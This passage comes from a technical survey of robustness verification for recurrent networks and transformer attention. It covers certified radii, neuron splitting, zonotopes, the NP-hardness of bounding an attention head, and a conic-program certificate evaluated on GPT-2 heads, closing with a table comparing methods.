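The radii are in the ∞-norm and apply to every strip. A better attack might succeed at a smaller distance, so the ratio overstates the looseness by an unknown amount, but this could explain the whole trend only if the attack got weaker on longer sequences. Ryou and colleagues found the same pattern, with their certified rate at ε = 0.01 falling from 91% with four strips to 63% with seven. When they perturbed one strip at a time, early strips had smaller certified radii than late ones, because an error at the first step passes through all the others.

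A simplified calculation shows why certified rates can collapse after a small increase in ε. Suppose the true width of the state's range shrinks by 10% per step while new input perturbations add s. The certified width follows the same rule, except that the relaxation also adds half the square of the current certified width. With s = 0.004, the true width settles at 0.04 and the certified width at about 0.055. Raising s to 0.006 increases the settled true width to 0.06, but the certified width then keeps growing. In a real LSTM, the bounds on the gates and the hidden state eventually stop this growth, usually long after the certificate has become useless.

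Splitting a neuron's input range gives tighter bounds. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from the bounds of Ko and colleagues. If these fail to certify robustness, they choose one neuron, divide its input range in two and certify each half separately. A ReLU split at zero is exactly linear on each side. For tanh and sigmoid, they choose the split point that leaves the smallest area between the bounding lines. They use an attribution score to select the neurons that affect the prediction most, and they split early time steps first because this also narrows the ranges at later steps.

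They mainly test ordinary recurrent networks with ReLU or tanh, but also small LSTMs with 4 to 32 units and one to seven steps. They leave GRUs for future work. For LSTMs with eight units, splitting proved 38 of the 49 certificates that had failed without it at two steps, but only 15 of 50 at seven. With 32 units and seven steps, it proved 8 of 50. Each certificate was retried at the first radius where the unsplit method failed, and the radii were only 0.001 apart, so splitting may increase the certified radius only slightly. Each split can double the number of cases, so the method cannot split everything in a long sequence.

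### Enclosures for attention

Shi and colleagues adapted linear bound propagation to attention in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1. The gate and signal from the earlier example become x = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and y = e₂, so

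xy = 0.5e₂ + 0.1e₁e₂.

A simple zonotope method replaces e₁e₂ with a new variable e₃ between −1 and 1. This adds an uncertainty of 0.1, the same as the McCormick gap.

More recent work improves parts of this approach. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends splitting to operations such as products. In the example, splitting the gate's range at 0.5 halves the gap to 0.05. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) compute the tightest possible softmax bound given ranges for the scores.

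According to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), existing transformer verifiers are valid and can be fast, but none guarantees how close its bound is to the true worst case. When a certificate fails, we therefore can't tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose. Ataei provides such a guarantee for a single attention head with fixed weights, where the tokens can move within balls or boxes. The bound applies to a linear function of the head's output, such as its contribution to one class's lead over another.

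### Why one attention head can be hard to certify

The softmax is comparatively easy to bound. Suppose the values are fixed and each score can vary independently within its own range. Raising a token's score increases the output if the token's value is above the current output and lowers it if the value is below. The output is therefore largest when the tokens with the largest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. With n tokens sorted by value, there are only n + 1 possible cutoffs between the two groups to check.

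The difficulty comes from the product of query and key. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard with only two tokens, one of them the query, if both vary in boxes, even when the values are fixed. In the proof, the output is an increasing function of uᵀQu′, where u and u′ are the changes in the two tokens and Q is a matrix. The maximum is at corners of the boxes, where every entry of u and u′ is 1 or −1. Q can encode a graph so that the best corners solve the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. This is the problem of dividing the graph's points into two groups with as many connections as possible between them.

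Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound every such head even approximately, to within 1/200 of its output range. This holds even if the score varies only over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, enough to change the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 3 to 7. These results concern the worst heads, so a particular head may still be easy to bound. They also depend on the corners of the boxes. For two tokens in balls around zero with fixed values, the largest score is the spectral norm of Q times the two radii. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls with more tokens.

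If the query is fixed, the worst case becomes easy to compute. Each score then depends on a single key token. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its value along the chosen direction. The output is

Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ),

and it can reach a level λ exactly if some choice of tokens makes Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) zero or more. Each term depends on one token, so one can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest λ that works. This gives the exact worst case and also an input that attains it.

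Suppose one of two tokens has its score and value fixed at 0, and the other has score t and value 1 − t, where t lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The output can reach 0.503 only if e^t(1 − t − 0.503) − 0.503 is at least 0 for some t in this range. The maximum of this expression is about −0.001, at t = −0.01, so the output cannot reach 0.503. The maximum output is about 0.5025.

The same method handles lists of allowed word substitutions, even if the query can change, by solving one fixed-query problem for each candidate query. A head that reads 20 tokens with ten candidates each has 10²⁰ possible inputs but requires solving only ten problems.

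### The conic certificate and its second-order accuracy

Bounding weights and values separately gives a loose bound in the two-token example. It pairs the largest weight, which occurs at t = 0.01, with the largest value, which occurs at t = −0.01, and gives a maximum output of about 0.5075. The output can rise by 0.0025 from its original value of 0.5, but this bound allows a rise of 0.0075. For smaller ranges of t, the bound still allows about three times the true rise. Ataei calls such a bound first-order accurate because its error shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation radius ρ. The error of a second-order accurate bound shrinks like ρ², so for small ρ it is negligible compared with the true change in the output.

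Ataei's certificate achieves second-order accuracy with a conic program, a convex optimisation problem whose constraints can include exponentials and positive semidefinite matrices. The program treats each product, such as an attention weight times the change in its token, as a separate unknown. It arranges these unknowns in one matrix and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of actual products always is. This constraint links a token's weight to its value, so the program cannot freely combine the best case of each.

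For the softmax, let a be an attention weight and t its logarithm. The program imposes a ≥ e^t exactly, but it relaxes a ≤ e^t by requiring only that a lie on or below the straight line joining the curve's endpoints over the range of t. If that range has width w, the gap between the line and the curve is at most w²/8 times the largest possible weight. With w = 0.2 and a weight of at most 0.5, the gap is at most 0.0025.

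Ataei proves that the total error is at most the sum of three terms, which come from the softmax line, from the query and key changing together, and from each weight changing together with its token. All three shrink like ρ², and one can compute them before solving the program. The softmax term counts only tokens whose value could raise the output, so loose bounds on the weights of other tokens don't increase it. Ataei also gives an example in which the error is of order ρ², so no analysis could prove a faster rate for this program.

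The experiments cover all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts and perturb the normalized tokens that each head takes as input. Ataei compares the conic bound with intervals and with two versions of linear bound propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN (which also optimises the slopes of its bounds). The table gives the median error as a percentage of the output's actual range, at a position that attends to five tokens.

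| Size of token change | Query | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Varies | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | Varies | 1,530% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | Varies | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |
| 1% | Fixed | 1,120% | 11% | 9.0% | 2.2% |

The conic bound was tighter in every comparison, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The errors of CROWN and α-CROWN also shrank roughly like ρ² in these tests, so the conic program's advantages are a smaller error and a proven rate. Optimising the slopes in α-CROWN much further changed the comparison by less than 0.1%.

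Ataei attributes the difference to linear bound propagation relaxing one operation at a time. For example, if 768 numbers form a vector of length at most ρ, the sum of their squares is at most ρ². But any single number can be as large as ρ, so bounding each square separately gives 768ρ². Tuning the slopes cannot remove this excess, because it comes from adding up worst cases that cannot occur together.

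The tighter bound takes far more computation. CROWN needed 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head and input, while the conic program needed a median of 22 seconds when the query varied. This rose to 382 seconds at a position that attends to 13 tokens. The conic program can also be inaccurate on a trained model. When tokens change by 1%, the scores of most GPT-2 heads can vary so much that every method gives a loose bound. Splitting the score ranges then lowered the conic program's median error from 8.7% to 2.0%, but required solving 24 programs per head.

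Numerical solvers add another risk because they stop at an approximate solution. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, the solver's answer was below an output that the head could produce. Ataei therefore computes a corrected bound that is valid even if the solver stops early, and a reviewer should check that any certificate from an optimiser includes such a correction.

The accuracy guarantee is for one head and does not certify GPT-2's predictions. A certificate for the whole model would also have to cover normalization, feed-forward layers and all later attention layers, which Ataei leaves for future work. Linear bound propagation can already pass through several layers, but its bounds may become very loose. Ataei predicts that it overestimates the part of a GPT-2 block that a linear approximation leaves out by a median factor of about 140. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds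 were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted.

### Choosing a method

A Lipschitz bound is worth computing first, because one calculation covers every input in the stated set. For a recurrent network that contracts, the bound also holds for sequences of any length, whereas the planes used in linear bound propagation get looser with every step. If the radius certified by the Lipschitz bound is too small, linear bound propagation is usually the next method to try on a short sequence or a small network. Conic programs are mainly useful for finding out whether an attention head's certificate failed because the head isn't robust or because the bound is too loose.

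| Method | Cost | Tightness | Network size so far | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | One calculation for all inputs in the set | Often very loose, unless training controls the constant | Billions of parameters, for networks without attention | Long or unlimited sequences, or networks designed for certification |
| Intervals | A few ordinary runs per input | Loosest of the enclosures | Large networks | Networks trained with interval bounds, or a quick first range for each factor |
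| Planes | Under a second for an attention head, seconds to minutes for an LSTM | Good for small perturbations, worse with each step or layer | LSTMs with four layers of 256 units | Trained networks with short sequences |
| Planes with splitting | Can double with every split | Better than planes alone, if few splits are enough | LSTMs with up to 32 units and seven steps | Certificates that narrowly fail |
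| Conic programs | Seconds to minutes per head and input | Tightest, with a proven error bound | One attention head reading about a dozen tokens | Studying single heads and checking faster methods |
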